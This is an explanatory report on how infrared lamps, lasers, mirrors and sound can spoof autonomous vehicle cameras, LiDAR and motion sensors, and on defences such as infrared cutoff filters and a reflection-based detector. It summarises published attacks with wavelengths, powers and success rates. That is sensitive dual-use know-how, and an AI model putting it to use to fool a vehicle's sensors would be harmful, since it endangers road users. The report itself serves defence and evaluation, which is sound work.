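# Filters and shields that protect autonomous vehicle sensors from light, laser and sound attacks

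## How light and sound can give a vehicle's sensors false readings

In an autonomous vehicle, cameras supply images, LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distances with laser pulses, and motion sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. Software uses this data to identify what is on the road, locate the vehicle, plan a path, and operate the steering and brakes. A sensor responds to light or vibration in the same way whether it comes from the road or from somebody with an infrared lamp, a laser, a mirror or a loudspeaker, so an attacker can falsify its readings without touching the vehicle's computers. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the false signal is part of the measurement before any digital message exists. Spoofing means making a sensor report something that is not there or miss something that is.

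In an early demonstration, *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues used equipment costing less than 60 US dollars to interfere with a driver-assistance camera (the MobilEye C2-270) and a LiDAR (the ibeo LUX 3) in the laboratory. Defences since then range from coated glass and foam to redesigned circuits and programs that inspect every video frame. Whether a defence can work against a given signal depends on how the sensor turns light or motion into numbers.

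### The camera

A camera's lens focuses the scene onto a silicon chip divided into pixels, often millions of them. Light entering a pixel frees electrons in the silicon, the pixel collects them during the exposure, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Silicon alone cannot separate colours, so manufacturers cover the pixels with a mosaic of tiny filters called the colour filter array. In the most common pattern, each block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue, and software estimates the full colour at every pixel from its neighbours.

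Silicon responds to wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres, well past the limit of human sight. Near-infrared light, from roughly 750 to 1,000 nanometres, therefore registers on the chip although people see little or none of it. Beyond about 800 nanometres, the red, green and blue filters in the colour filter array all let much of the light through, so an infrared lamp adds signal to all three colours and appears in the image as a whitish or purplish glow. The usual remedy is an infrared cutoff filter, a coated or absorbing layer in front of the chip that passes visible light and blocks near-infrared light. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, states that automotive cameras carry filters that block wavelengths above roughly 700 nanometres, but there is at least one exception among production cars.

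Bright light can also disrupt a camera, which continually adjusts its exposure and gain to suit the scene. A strong lamp may make the camera reduce its sensitivity so far that everything else goes dark, as when oncoming headlights at night hide a sign or a pedestrian. If the camera can't reduce its sensitivity enough, the pixels saturate, meaning they receive more light than they can represent and their output stays at the maximum. Petit and colleagues partially blinded a camera through saturation with a 650 nm red laser, which they ranked ahead of an 850 nm infrared LED and a panel of 940 nm LEDs. The three sources differed in more than wavelength, so the ranking is only a loose guide to the camera's sensitivity to each wavelength.

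The blinding tests ran at distances of 50 centimetres to 2 metres. Light that spreads evenly from a lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a lamp needs about 625 times the output to have the same effect at 50 metres as at 2 metres. A laser beam spreads far less, which is one reason lasers and lamps need separate defences.

### LiDAR

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction, waits for the echo, and computes

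distance = speed of light × time / 2,

where the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo that returns after 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) has covered 120 metres, so the object is 60 metres away. The sensor repeats this thousands of times a second while it sweeps the beam around, and the results form a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces it has hit.

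A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, with each nanosecond corresponding to 15 centimetres. If a forged pulse reaches the receiver 200 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fired, the sensor computes a surface at 30 metres where there may be only air. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) list wavelength, pulse width and timing as the properties an attacker must match. Some sensors accept several echoes for each pulse, and the ibeo LUX 3 accepts up to three. This helps in rain, where a droplet may return the first echo and a car the second, but it also means that an extra pulse is not unusual.

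False pulses can also mask or displace true ones, so that a real object disappears from the point cloud, and strong light can saturate the receiver. A mirror can cause false readings without a laser. LiDAR calculates an object's position as if the pulse travelled in a straight line, so when a mirror deflects the pulse, the sensor either gets no echo or plots some other object where nothing stands.

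### Accelerometers and gyroscopes

Vehicles measure their own motion with MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) sensors, chips built around a microscopic moving mass. In an accelerometer, the mass hangs on silicon springs. When the vehicle speeds up, the mass lags behind, which changes the capacitance between the mass and fixed plates beside it. An amplifier turns that tiny change into a usable voltage, a low-pass filter removes oscillations faster than any real movement of the vehicle, and a sampler reads the voltage at regular intervals and converts it to numbers.

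The mass and springs respond most strongly to vibration or sound at their resonant frequency. Stiffening the sensor raises this frequency and helps it resist sound at the old one, but also weakens its signal, so designers cannot simply move the frequency out of an attacker's reach. For slow movements, the mass shifts by a distance equal to the acceleration divided by (2π × resonant frequency)². At a resonant frequency of 5,000 hertz, an acceleration equal to gravity moves the mass by about 10 nanometres. Doubling the frequency reduces that movement to a quarter.

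A gyroscope measures rotation using a mass that its electronics keep vibrating in one direction. When the vehicle turns, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways in step with that vibration, and the size of the sideways movement gives the rate of turn. The rotation signal is therefore a fast vibration at a fixed frequency, and sound close to that frequency can register as rotation. An ordinary low-pass filter in front of the sensor's detection circuit would remove the rotation signal along with the sound.

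Sound moves the mass inside a motion sensor, and the later stages can add to the error. An overloaded amplifier clips the signal, and aliasing in the sampler makes a fast oscillation appear as a slow one. The false readings can affect cameras as well as navigation. Some cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture, and Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which sound disturbs the stabiliser and blurs the image until the detection software fails.

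### Where a defence can act

Defenses for each sensor can act before the sensing element, in the sensor's electronics, or in software that processes the output.

| Sensor | Before the sensing element | In the electronics | In software on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Infrared cutoff filter, polariser, hood, diffractive cover | Exposure and gain control | Detection of infrared patterns, removal of laser light |
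| LiDAR | Optical filter that passes only the laser's own wavelength | Randomised pulse timing, pulses with a recognisable signature | Checks for points that violate occlusion or do not persist |
| Accelerometer, gyroscope | Cover that absorbs sound or isolates vibration | Amplifier with more headroom, better low-pass filter, changed sampling times | Recovery of the true motion, comparison with other sensors |

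A shield is a part in the first column that weakens the attacking signal. A software filter is a program in the last column that detects a false signal and then raises an alarm or removes it.

A filter or shield can block an attack before it corrupts the sensor's data. Software has to work with the data the sensor delivers, so it can estimate the true value of a saturated pixel but not recover it. However, shields separate signals only by crude physical properties such as wavelength or frequency. An infrared cutoff filter doesn't stop a red laser, because the camera needs red light. Software can use finer distinctions, such as whether an object behaves plausibly from one frame to the next, and manufacturers can send it to cars already on the road.

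### How to judge a defence

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or video frames in which the attack produces the wrong output. A per-frame rate by itself is not enough to determine whether the car would brake, because a vehicle's tracking software follows objects over many frames and tolerates brief errors. If an attack worked in 90 percent of frames and each frame were independent, it would succeed in ten consecutive frames only about 35 percent of the time. In practice frames are not independent, and tracking can also help the attacker by carrying a false object through frames in which the attack fails.

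Evaluating a detector requires both its true positive rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake. Typically, a detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

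A detector can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms to use in a car. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so even a false positive rate of 0.1 percent means 108 false alarms an hour. If the vehicle brakes at each one, the defence is more dangerous than the attack, which most cars will never encounter. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the warning. The true positive rate at a false positive rate low enough for daily driving is more informative than the AUC, which averages over all thresholds, including unusable ones.

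The hardest test for a defence is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it. Such an attacker could switch to a wavelength that a filter doesn't remove, or use a steadier beam against a program that looks for flicker. Zhang and colleagues note that stronger and adaptive spoofers can undermine hardware defences, and cite attacks on the newest generation of LiDARs as an example.

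A fair test of a defence runs the same attack with and without it and reports the distance, angle, signal strength, ambient light and vehicle speed for both. It includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. It also measures false alarms, added delay and any loss of light, range or sensitivity on ordinary journeys, at night, in rain and against a low sun. Even a plain piece of glass can have drawbacks. Petit and colleagues note that some camera systems deliberately record infrared to separate objects better in the dark, which an infrared cutoff filter would prevent. They also warn that added optics and cameras take up space and processing power and increase cost, a major concern in the car industry.

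### What researchers have shown on vehicles and what only in laboratories

There is little evidence from real driving. Khan and colleagues examined 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, of which only 15 include real-world testing and fewer cover varied weather and light. Many of the others use simulators or alter stored images or point clouds from recorded drives, such as those in the KITTI dataset. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against sensor fusion, in which a vehicle combines data from several sensors, as self-driving cars normally do.

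Together, the surveys support a rough ranking by sensor better than they support a list of attacks proven on cars. Light attacks on cameras have the most accessible physical demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues report that the light is hard to aim and align, and that it affects nearby objects less because they fill many pixels and are harder to distort. Researchers have made particular commercial LiDAR sensors detect objects that weren't there and miss real ones. It remains difficult to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern sensor, where a false car would most directly force hard braking. The survey describes an alternative in which a false vehicle appears farther away and moves so that the car's software predicts a collision, but this is based on analysis and not on a road test.

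Sound attacks on motion sensors rank lowest. They work on sensors and drones, but Zhang and colleagues rate their real-world feasibility as limited because the sound source must be close and precisely aligned, and background noise, damping and the sensor's mounting interfere. One variant, which uses a pulsed laser to shake a gyroscope, has been demonstrated only in the laboratory.

The surveys disagree on fusion. Zhang and colleagues consider it a serious obstacle to single-sensor attacks, though not a guaranteed defence, since a camera may still see a car that has vanished from the LiDAR data. Khan and colleagues consider the fusion software itself a target, and simulated a combined infrared and LiDAR attack that produces a phantom pedestrian. They used no lamp or laser, but pasted pedestrian images and perfectly aligned clusters of points into KITTI recordings. This is decent evidence that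 fusion would accept two false signals that agree. It is still unknown whether anyone could produce such signals at a moving car within the 10 to 50 milliseconds the attack allows. Defences have had even less attention, as about three quarters of the studies in the same survey propose no countermeasure or only a narrow one.

UNECE's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires manufacturers to assess risks that include "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and to apply proportionate mitigations, but it does not mention cameras, LiDAR, light or sound. The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 governs how companies manage such risks. It prescribes no specific technology, according to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), and ISO (2021) describes it as not legally mandatory.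 Work on a second edition was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change of scope, according to Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025).

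## An infrared cutoff filter on the camera

None of these rules requires an infrared cutoff filter on a car's cameras, although the part is small and its effect is easy to test. FLIR's *Infrared Cut-Off Filters*, a data page from a maker of industrial cameras, lists a glass filter 14 millimetres square and 1 millimetre thick.

### How the filter blocks near-infrared light

A filter's cutoff wavelength is the wavelength at which it passes half the light. FLIR's filter has a cutoff of 680 nanometres, give or take 10. It passes more than 85 percent of the light between 420 and 650 nanometres. Between 750 and 1,100 nanometres it passes 1 percent on average and always less than 3 percent. Transmission falls gradually between 650 and 750 nanometres because no real filter changes from clear to opaque at a single wavelength.

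An absorbing filter contains a dye or metal ions, often copper, that absorb near-infrared light and turn it into heat. An interference filter reflects the infrared instead. It is clear glass coated with dozens of thin layers that alternate between a high and a low refractive index, and each boundary between layers reflects a little light. If a layer is a quarter of a wavelength thick, light that crosses it and comes back travels half a wavelength farther than light reflected at its front. Reflection at one of the two boundaries also flips the wave, which has the same effect as another half wavelength, so the two reflections leave in step and reinforce each other. Together, the layers reflect nearly all the light near that wavelength. At visible wavelengths, the reflections are out of step and largely cancel, so the light passes through. FLIR's filter uses clear glass, so the coating must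 block the infrared.

The two types behave differently when light arrives at a slant. In an interference filter, the whole blocked band moves towards shorter wavelengths, roughly according to

cutoff at angle θ = cutoff at 0° × √(1 − (sin θ / n)²),

where n is the effective refractive index of the coating. If n is 1.8, a fairly typical value, a cutoff of 680 nanometres moves to about 653 for light at 30 degrees. The corners of the picture, where light usually reaches the filter at the steepest angles, therefore lose some red. The far end of the blocked band moves too, from 1,100 to about 1,057 nanometres, and infrared beyond that can leak in, although silicon hardly responds to it. An absorbing filter has no such shift. Slanting light takes a longer path through it, so it blocks slightly more, but its slope is usually gentler. Some cameras combine the two types.

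An attacker can respond to a filter by turning up the power. If the filter passes 1 percent of the light, a lamp needs 100 times the output to have the same effect, and at 3 percent it needs about 33 times. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) made classifiers misread traffic signs with a 26-milliwatt infrared laser. With a filter that passes 3 percent, the same effect would take nearly 900 milliwatts, well above the 500 milliwatts at which the most dangerous class of lasers begins. The attacker could also choose a wavelength on the filter's slope, around 700 to 740 nanometres, but the light would be easier for people to see. In the dark, people can see a deep red glow even from 850 nm lamps, according to the review *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022).

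### The same sensor with and without a filter

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers mounted 860-nanometre infrared LEDs on the blades of a fan spinning in front of traffic signs. A camera records the moving lights as a solid shape, such as a bright disc, while people see the sign through a nearly transparent blur. The researchers filmed the signs with a Sony IMX708 sensor that had no cutoff filter, and counted every video frame in which a classifier misread the sign. Their two main classifiers were ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, both trained on a standard set of German traffic signs.

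These are the attack success rates for a 30-centimetre display showing a full disc:

| Sign | Classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h limit | ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h limit | ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

When the fan kept spinning with its LEDs off, both classifiers read every sign correctly, so the light, not the hardware in front of the sign, caused the errors. The low rates at 5 metres are only partly reassuring, because a car that first reads a stop sign correctly at that distance has little room to brake.

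The attack needs dim light because the camera's exposure has to last at least one turn of the fan to capture the whole shape, and exposures in bright daylight are too short. At night, with two LED car headlights shining on the sign, the success rate was 100 percent in 26 of 32 combinations of sign, pattern, classifier and distance. The researchers also put a 15-centimetre display on a 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park and drove a car towards it from 30 metres away at no more than 10 km/h. Over five runs, the seven classifiers got between 23 and 98 percent of frames wrong. ConvNeXt small misclassified about 80 percent in every run, while ResNet-50 misclassified between 28 and 64 percent.

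The researchers compared the same type of sensor with and without a near-infrared cutoff filter. Without the filter, the attack succeeded in every image on both classifiers. With it, the LED display disappeared from the images and the classifiers read every one correctly, with an average confidence of about 93 percent. A second light pattern gave the same result. There is no evidence that the filter made the signs harder to read. For comparison, in the earlier daytime stop-sign test, with the LEDs off and no filter, average confidence was 98 percent for ResNet-50 and 71 percent for ConvNeXt small.

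This is strong but narrow evidence that the filter removed the display, because the sensor and the processing stayed the same. However, the account of the test covers only signs and gives no distance or number of images. It also doesn't report how much the filter impairs a camera's ability to detect an unlit pedestrian.

The result should carry over to other near-infrared attacks, because the filter acts before any software and does not depend on the classifier. The 2021 infrared lamp attack mainly used light at 780 to 850 nm. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected patterns onto signs with an 808 nm lamp and acknowledge that a filter would hide these patterns from the camera completely. FLIR's filter passes less than 3 percent of the light at all these wavelengths.

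An infrared cutoff filter does not block visible light, including light from a red laser or an LED display. Kühr and colleagues also built a fan with coloured LEDs, and its blue, cyan and magenta discs made a classifier misread a stop sign in every frame from 5 to 20 metres. Red, green and yellow discs failed at 5 metres and had mixed results farther away. Drivers can see such a display, which makes it less stealthy.

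### Which vehicles lack the filter

It is hard to find out how many cars lack the filter. Khan and colleagues state in their survey that automotive cameras have one. Sato and colleagues write that manufacturers seldom disclose such details, and that to the best of their knowledge the Tesla Model 3's cameras have none. Zimmer and colleagues write that most modern vehicles often lack filters. They say that sensing systems from Mobileye and Mercedes are sensitive to near-infrared light, and that the STURDeCAM88, a recent camera module from e-con Systems, has no filter.

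For Tesla, both papers rely on *I Can See the Light*, in which Wang, Yao and colleagues describe how they made a Model 3 detect an infrared lamp as a red traffic light in 2021. This is good evidence about one car from that time, but rather weak evidence about cars on sale now. None of these statements comes from a car manufacturer. Zimmer and colleagues disclosed their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi.

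### Why a manufacturer might leave it out

The best reason to leave out the filter is night vision. Low-beam headlights reach only about 60 metres, as Li and colleagues note. Moonlight and halogen lamps contain infrared that an unfiltered camera can use, and a car can also carry its own infrared lamp, which lights the road without dazzling anyone. Early infrared lamps used 850 nanometres, but 940 is now preferred because it is completely invisible and sunlight is less than half as strong there as at 850. Silicon sensors respond less at 940 nanometres, but one pixel design made for near-infrared light still converts 50 percent of the photons at that wavelength into electrons, compared with 70 percent at 850.

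How much night vision a car would lose with a filter depends on its lights. White LED headlights emit almost no near-infrared light, so a car that has them and no infrared lamp probably gains much less from an unfiltered camera than a car with halogen headlights. This is consistent with the night tests of the spinning display, in which the classifiers read every sign at up to 20 metres under LED headlights when the display was off, presumably by visible light. But traffic signs reflect headlights strongly, and a pedestrian in dark clothes beyond the beam is much harder to detect. Wang and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues both argue against the filter because of its effect at night, but neither paper reports a measured loss of detection range, which a manufacturer would need to know.

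Wang and colleagues also connect the missing filter to the colour filter arrays that carmakers choose. Many forward cameras use RCCB (red, clear, clear, blue) or RCCC (red and three clear) instead of the usual red, two greens and blue. A clear pixel has no colour filter, so it collects more light. The paper reports that the Model 3 uses RCCB in its front and side cameras, and argues correctly that a cutoff filter would worsen their performance at night. But behind a cutoff filter, clear pixels would still collect more visible light than coloured ones. The filter may even improve an RCCB camera's colour. Such a camera has no green pixels, so it estimates green by subtracting red and blue from clear, and infrared reaching all of these pixels distorts the result.

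Colour is already a weak point of these arrays. *The GYYCy Color Filter Array* (2026) describes a loss of colour accuracy and, more importantly for a car, poorer separation of traffic lights and lane markings. *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities* (2022) reports that some of the arrays do not distinguish yellow signals from red well, and proposes moving the edge of the red filter to correct this.

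Ordinary colour cameras have an infrared cutoff filter to keep their colours accurate. Without it, daylight pictures turn reddish or pinkish, according to Arducam's *IR Sensitive Camera with IRCUT*. In its guide *When (and Why) to Choose a Color Camera Without an IR Cut* (2025), the camera maker The Imaging Source treats unfiltered models as variants for uses such as low light. Wang and colleagues make nearly the opposite claim, that after adding a filter the colour information "will be inaccurate or wrong". This seems right only for a camera whose software already expects unfiltered pictures. The manufacturer would then have to recalibrate the colours and perhaps retrain the recognition software, which is a significant expense for an existing model but a weak argument against filters in a new one.

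The cost argument is even weaker. Wang and colleagues estimate that a filter costs 100 to 150 US dollars and a camera about 1,000, so filters would raise the hardware cost by 10 to 15 percent. With at least six cameras per car, the filters would cost at least 600 to 900 dollars. They cite an optics supplier's catalogue and a distributor's page for a depth-camera starter kit for these prices, but neither is a good guide to what a carmaker pays for parts by the million.

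A cheap mass-produced camera is a better comparison. Raspberry Pi launched its camera module with the IMX708, the sensor in the spinning-display test, in 2023 for 25 dollars, with or without the filter. A filter in a car will cost more than one in a hobby camera because it has to survive years of heat, cold and vibration. Carmakers don't usually publish what they pay for such parts, so the true figure is uncertain, but 100 dollars is probably at least ten times too high. Zimmer and colleagues repeat the cost objection, noting that Tesla sold more than 600,000 cars in the United States in 2023, but they cite Wang and colleagues and give no new price.

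Retrofitting the filter to cars already on the road would require opening or replacing their sealed cameras and then recalibrating them. Kühr and colleagues consider this potentially infeasible. They also propose a program that looks for traces of the infrared display in the image.

### Ways to keep infrared vision

*How does IR light influence camera color reproduction?*, by Adimec, another camera maker, describes three options for a camera that must work day and night: a cutoff filter that slides away after dark, a fixed filter that passes a band of infrared, or no cutoff filter.

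The sliding filter gives accurate colour by day and full sensitivity at night. It is poorly suited to stopping the spinning display, because that attack works at dusk and at night, when the filter is out of the way. It would help more against the projected patterns of Zimmer and colleagues, which worked at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. The filter also adds a moving part to a camera that shakes whenever the car moves.

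A fixed filter could pass visible light and a narrow band around 940 nanometres, to match an infrared lamp on the car. It would block the 860 nm LEDs of the spinning display and most of the other sources in these papers. Attackers could switch to 940 nm LEDs, which are easy to buy, so the filter would protect the camera only until they learned about it.

RGB-infrared sensors have infrared-only pixels beside the coloured ones. e-con Systems' *RGB-IR Technology Deep Dive* presents them as a replacement for the mechanical switch, and Li and colleagues report that the sensor maker OmniVision already sells such systems for cars. The coloured pixels still receive infrared, so the camera must estimate that infrared and subtract it. Suppose a red pixel with a maximum reading of 255 receives 90 units of red light and 60 of infrared. It reads 150, the infrared pixel beside it reads 60, and subtracting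 gives the correct 90. If an attacker's lamp adds 300 units of infrared, the red pixel saturates at 255 and subtraction can't recover the red value. Subtraction might therefore remove a weak infrared pattern from the colour picture, but it would not remove a strong one.

The infrared pixels would at least let the software detect that a sign was unusually bright in the infrared, which it can't do with an ordinary camera. Kühr and colleagues used only the IMX708, so their results don't show how the display would affect an RGB-infrared sensor.

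Using two cameras avoids the compromise. One has a cutoff filter and is used for signs, signals and lane markings, and the other is used to detect people and obstacles in the dark. If the second camera is sensitive to near-infrared light, an attacker can still dazzle it or show it false objects, but can't use it to make the car misread a sign. It could also be a thermal camera, which detects the heat that bodies give off at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres and needs no lamp. Near-infrared LEDs would not show up on it as they do on a silicon sensor. Wang and colleagues suggest making up for the lost night vision with LiDAR, which cost about 5,000 dollars a unit in 2021. Any second sensor costs far more than a filter, although many self-driving cars already carry several kinds of sensor.

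### Infrared-absorbing film on the signs

Zimmer and colleagues also tried protecting the sign instead of the camera. They put infrared-absorbing films on a 20 km/h speed limit sign to keep an attacker's infrared light from reflecting into the camera. They photographed the sign under ambient light, infrared light and both together. They rejected the idea because the film made the sign considerably harder to recognize in ambient light, though they give no recognition rates.

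The likely cause is that the films also absorb some visible light. Light from the sun or a headlight passes through the film both before and after it reflects off the sign, so a film that passes 70 percent of visible light leaves only 49 percent of the sign's brightness. A clearer film might do better, but road authorities would have to fit it to every sign that needed protection. It also wouldn't block light from the spinning display, which sits in front of the sign and shines straight at the camera.

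## Detecting infrared lamps by their missing reflection

A car whose cameras have no cutoff filter needs software to tell an infrared lamp from a visible one. In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed what appears to be the first such program for vehicles, in the same paper as their lamp attack. The program classifies a lamp as infrared if it has no visible reflection. This assumes that a real red light casts a red glow on the road while the road absorbs infrared light, but measurements of real roads contradict this assumption.

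### What the lamps did to two cars

The researchers surveyed 100 men and 100 women to check that drivers would not notice the LEDs. Seven of the 200 could see light above 780 nanometres, and none could see it above 900. Cameras recorded the LEDs as magenta, which was close enough to red to mislead a Tesla Model 3.

In the first test, the LEDs were inside a small model traffic light in front of the car. At 20 watts the car's screen showed a red signal, and at 30 watts it also showed a stop line. The model looked unlit to the driver. Even at 30 watts, the car detected the light only from about 10 metres away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. The paper describes what the screen showed but does not report any braking.

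The lamps also produced false objects. The Model 3 combines three forward cameras, so the researchers dazzled two of them and placed a drone carrying infrared LEDs in view of the third. The car's screen then displayed a sedan, a truck and a pedestrian, although only one vehicle was ahead. The car warned of a blinded camera only when all three were blinded.

The second car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ equipped for self-driving tests. It located itself by SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). The software picks out distinctive points in the camera's picture, finds them again in later frames, and calculates the car's movement from how far they have shifted. The researchers placed 74 blinking infrared LEDs in an indoor car park. The LEDs were bright and looked alike, so the software often mistook one for another. The calculated path broke into pieces, one leading up into the sky, and the car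 needed six interventions in about 430 metres. Outdoors, satellite positioning might have corrected some of these errors.

### How the detector works

The program goes through each camera frame in six steps:

1. **Find the light sources.** A small neural network, with a single convolutional layer of 32 filters, picks out the lights. The researchers trained it on two public driving datasets, one of them recorded at night, and on their own recordings from a city centre and an indoor car park.
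2. **Keep the lights that are close to red.** The program treats all other lights as harmless.
3. **Exclude surfaces that reflect infrared.** An object detection network, YOLOv5, finds cars, because their paint reflects infrared light. The program also excludes brightly coloured objects and smooth ones such as road signs and mirrors.
4. **Choose a surface to examine.** The road is always the first choice, because it is easy to identify and, according to the paper, reflects visible light but absorbs infrared.
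5. **Match reflections to lamps.** The program picks out lit patches on the road using a brightness threshold that depends on where the lamp is. It then pairs patches with lamps by colour and intensity. This can work with several red lamps in view, because distance and angle make each look slightly different to the camera.
6. **Raise an alarm.** If a lamp has no clear reflection, the program classifies it as infrared and alerts the driver.

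The second step may let some attacks through. A strong infrared lamp saturates the camera's pixels, so its centre can look white. A program that treats white lights as harmless would then not check for a reflection. The paper doesn't give the colour threshold or explain how the program handles saturated pixels.

The alarm also leaves the false red light in the car's data, so someone still has to decide how to respond. That might be acceptable in a car with an attentive driver, but a driverless car would need a rule. The obvious rule, ignoring any red light without a reflection, would sometimes make the car drive through a real red light.

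### What an AUC of 0.82 means

Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for both the stage that finds reddish lights and the stage that excludes reflective materials, but only 0.82 for the whole detector. The detector therefore rates an infrared lamp as more suspicious than a harmless light 82 percent of the time.

The paper doesn't give a threshold for use in a car, the expected false positive rate, or the number of lamps and scenes tested. If the scores of infrared lamps and harmless lights roughly follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.82, a threshold that catches 90 percent of the infrared lamps would also flag about half of the harmless lights. A threshold that flags only 1 percent of the harmless lights would catch about 15 percent of the infrared lamps. The actual scores may be distributed differently, but no likely distribution makes 0.82 good enough for a car.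 A car driving through a city at night can pass hundreds of red signals and tail-lights, so even a 1 percent false positive rate means several false alarms per trip. Wang and colleagues consider 0.82 sufficient to alert a driver to a possible attack, which seems too generous because drivers would probably learn to ignore the warning.

The whole detector performs worse than its two filtering stages because those stages have easier tasks. One recognises lights and the other recognises materials, but neither distinguishes infrared from visible light. The later steps do that by choosing a surface and matching reflections. The paper gives no separate AUC for these steps, but they probably cause most of the loss in performance, since the filtering stages make few errors. The researchers attribute the loss to the several thresholds they set for choosing a surface and to interference from other lights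 at night. They considered using deep learning to predict where a reflection should appear, but thought it would need too much computation to run in real time.

### Do roads absorb infrared light?

Choosing a better surface would not help if roads reflect infrared light about as well as red light. The evidence in the 2021 paper is a test in which the researchers shone visible magenta light and 850 nm infrared light at a white wall and a green wall, and photographed each with a Sony IMX689 sensor. The camera recorded the visible light on both walls and the infrared light on neither, so they concluded that the walls had absorbed the infrared. They also cite two references for the claim that infrared light is absorbed more than visible light. One of them, Pegau, Gray and Zaneveld's *Absorption and attenuation of visible and near-infrared light in water* (1997), reports measurements of fresh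 and salt water, which are weak evidence about a dry wall or road.

Field measurements of roads give a different result. Staenz and Itten, in *Reflective Properties of Asphalt and Concrete Surfaces*, measured eight types of surface. The asphalt reflected 5 to 11 percent of visible light and 6 to 13 percent of near-infrared, and the concrete reflected 9 to 35 percent of visible light and 12 to 40 percent of near-infrared. Herold and Roberts (2005), in *Spectral characteristics of asphalt road aging and deterioration*, also found higher reflectance in the infrared on streets in Goleta, California. Recently paved roads reflected 2 to 4 percentage points more light at 830 nanometres (near-infrared) than at 490 (blue-green), and the gap was larger on older roads. The reflectance of new asphalt rises steadily with wavelength, so the gap between red and infrared is smaller than the gap between blue-green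 and infrared.

Asphalt therefore absorbs around 90 percent of both kinds of light and reflects slightly more of the infrared. The road's absorption of infrared light probably does not explain why the detector worked as well as it did.

The third step relies on visible brightness to indicate what reflects infrared, which can fail for cloth and paint. Haran and Chien measured 98 samples of cotton and polyester in *Infrared Reflectivity of Pedestrian Mannequin for Autonomous Emergency Braking Testing* (2016). Most reflected between 41 and 75 percent of the light from 800 to 1,100 nanometres, and colour was not a reliable indicator of how much. One black cotton print reflected 4 percent, while a plain black polyester reflected 69 percent. A filter that excludes bright colours would keep both, although the polyester reflects infrared about as well as many white fabrics.

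The closest figures for car paint come from Euro NCAP's *Global Vehicle Target Specification* (2018), which describes a soft dummy car for testing automatic brakes. To imitate a white hatchback, the dummy's white vinyl must reflect more than 70 percent of light between 850 and 910 nanometres, and its black rear bumper must reflect less than 10 percent. These are requirements for the dummy, not measurements of real paint, but they support the decision to exclude light-coloured cars.

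Later attacks also show that unfiltered cameras can record infrared light reflected from traffic signs. Sato and colleagues used a laser as the source, and Zimmer and colleagues used ordinary lamps. Their results contradict the general claim about surfaces, but not the road test, because the detector excludes signs. The filter test by Kühr and colleagues is more relevant because their unfiltered camera also recorded infrared reflections in the scene around the LED display, and the filter removed those reflections.

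An infrared cutoff filter may also explain the wall test. The IMX689 is a smartphone sensor, and smartphone cameras normally have such a filter. It lets through a small fraction of the infrared, so a bright lamp pointed at the camera still shows up, but the lamp's reflection from a wall is thousands of times dimmer and would disappear. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their camera had a filter, or whether the visible and infrared lamps were equally strong. If the camera had a filter, the test measured the filter's effect rather than the wall's, and the result would not apply to the unfiltered cameras the detector is supposed to protect.

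### Dry roads, wet roads and daylight

Even a real red light is hard to confirm on a dry road. A traffic signal with a typical intensity of 200 candelas, hanging 5 metres up, puts at most

200 / 5² = 8 lux

on the road below. The true figure is much lower, because the signal's lens directs most of the light towards approaching drivers. Street lighting often supplies 10 lux or more, so the red glow is faint even at night, and the detector could easily miss it and raise a false alarm.

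The test does not work in daylight. The signal would brighten the road by less than 1 percent under an overcast sky of 1,000 lux, and by less than 0.01 percent in full sun. Wang and colleagues ran their attack mainly at night because sunlight interfered with their LEDs, so a detector that works only at night would still cover the attack as they tested it. But they note that an attacker could buy stronger lamps for use by day.

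On a wet road, the detector would make the opposite error and accept an infrared lamp as a real red light. A film of water reflects light fairly well at shallow angles. If a signal is 5 metres up and 40 metres away, smooth water reflects more than a third of the light that strikes it at the angle needed to reach a camera at windscreen height. This makes real signals easy to confirm, but water reflects near-infrared light almost equally well. Water absorbs more infrared than visible light, as the paper's reference on water would suggest, but a film one millimetre deep absorbs only about 1 percent of 850 nm light on the way in and out. An infrared lamp would therefore also leave a bright streak on the road.

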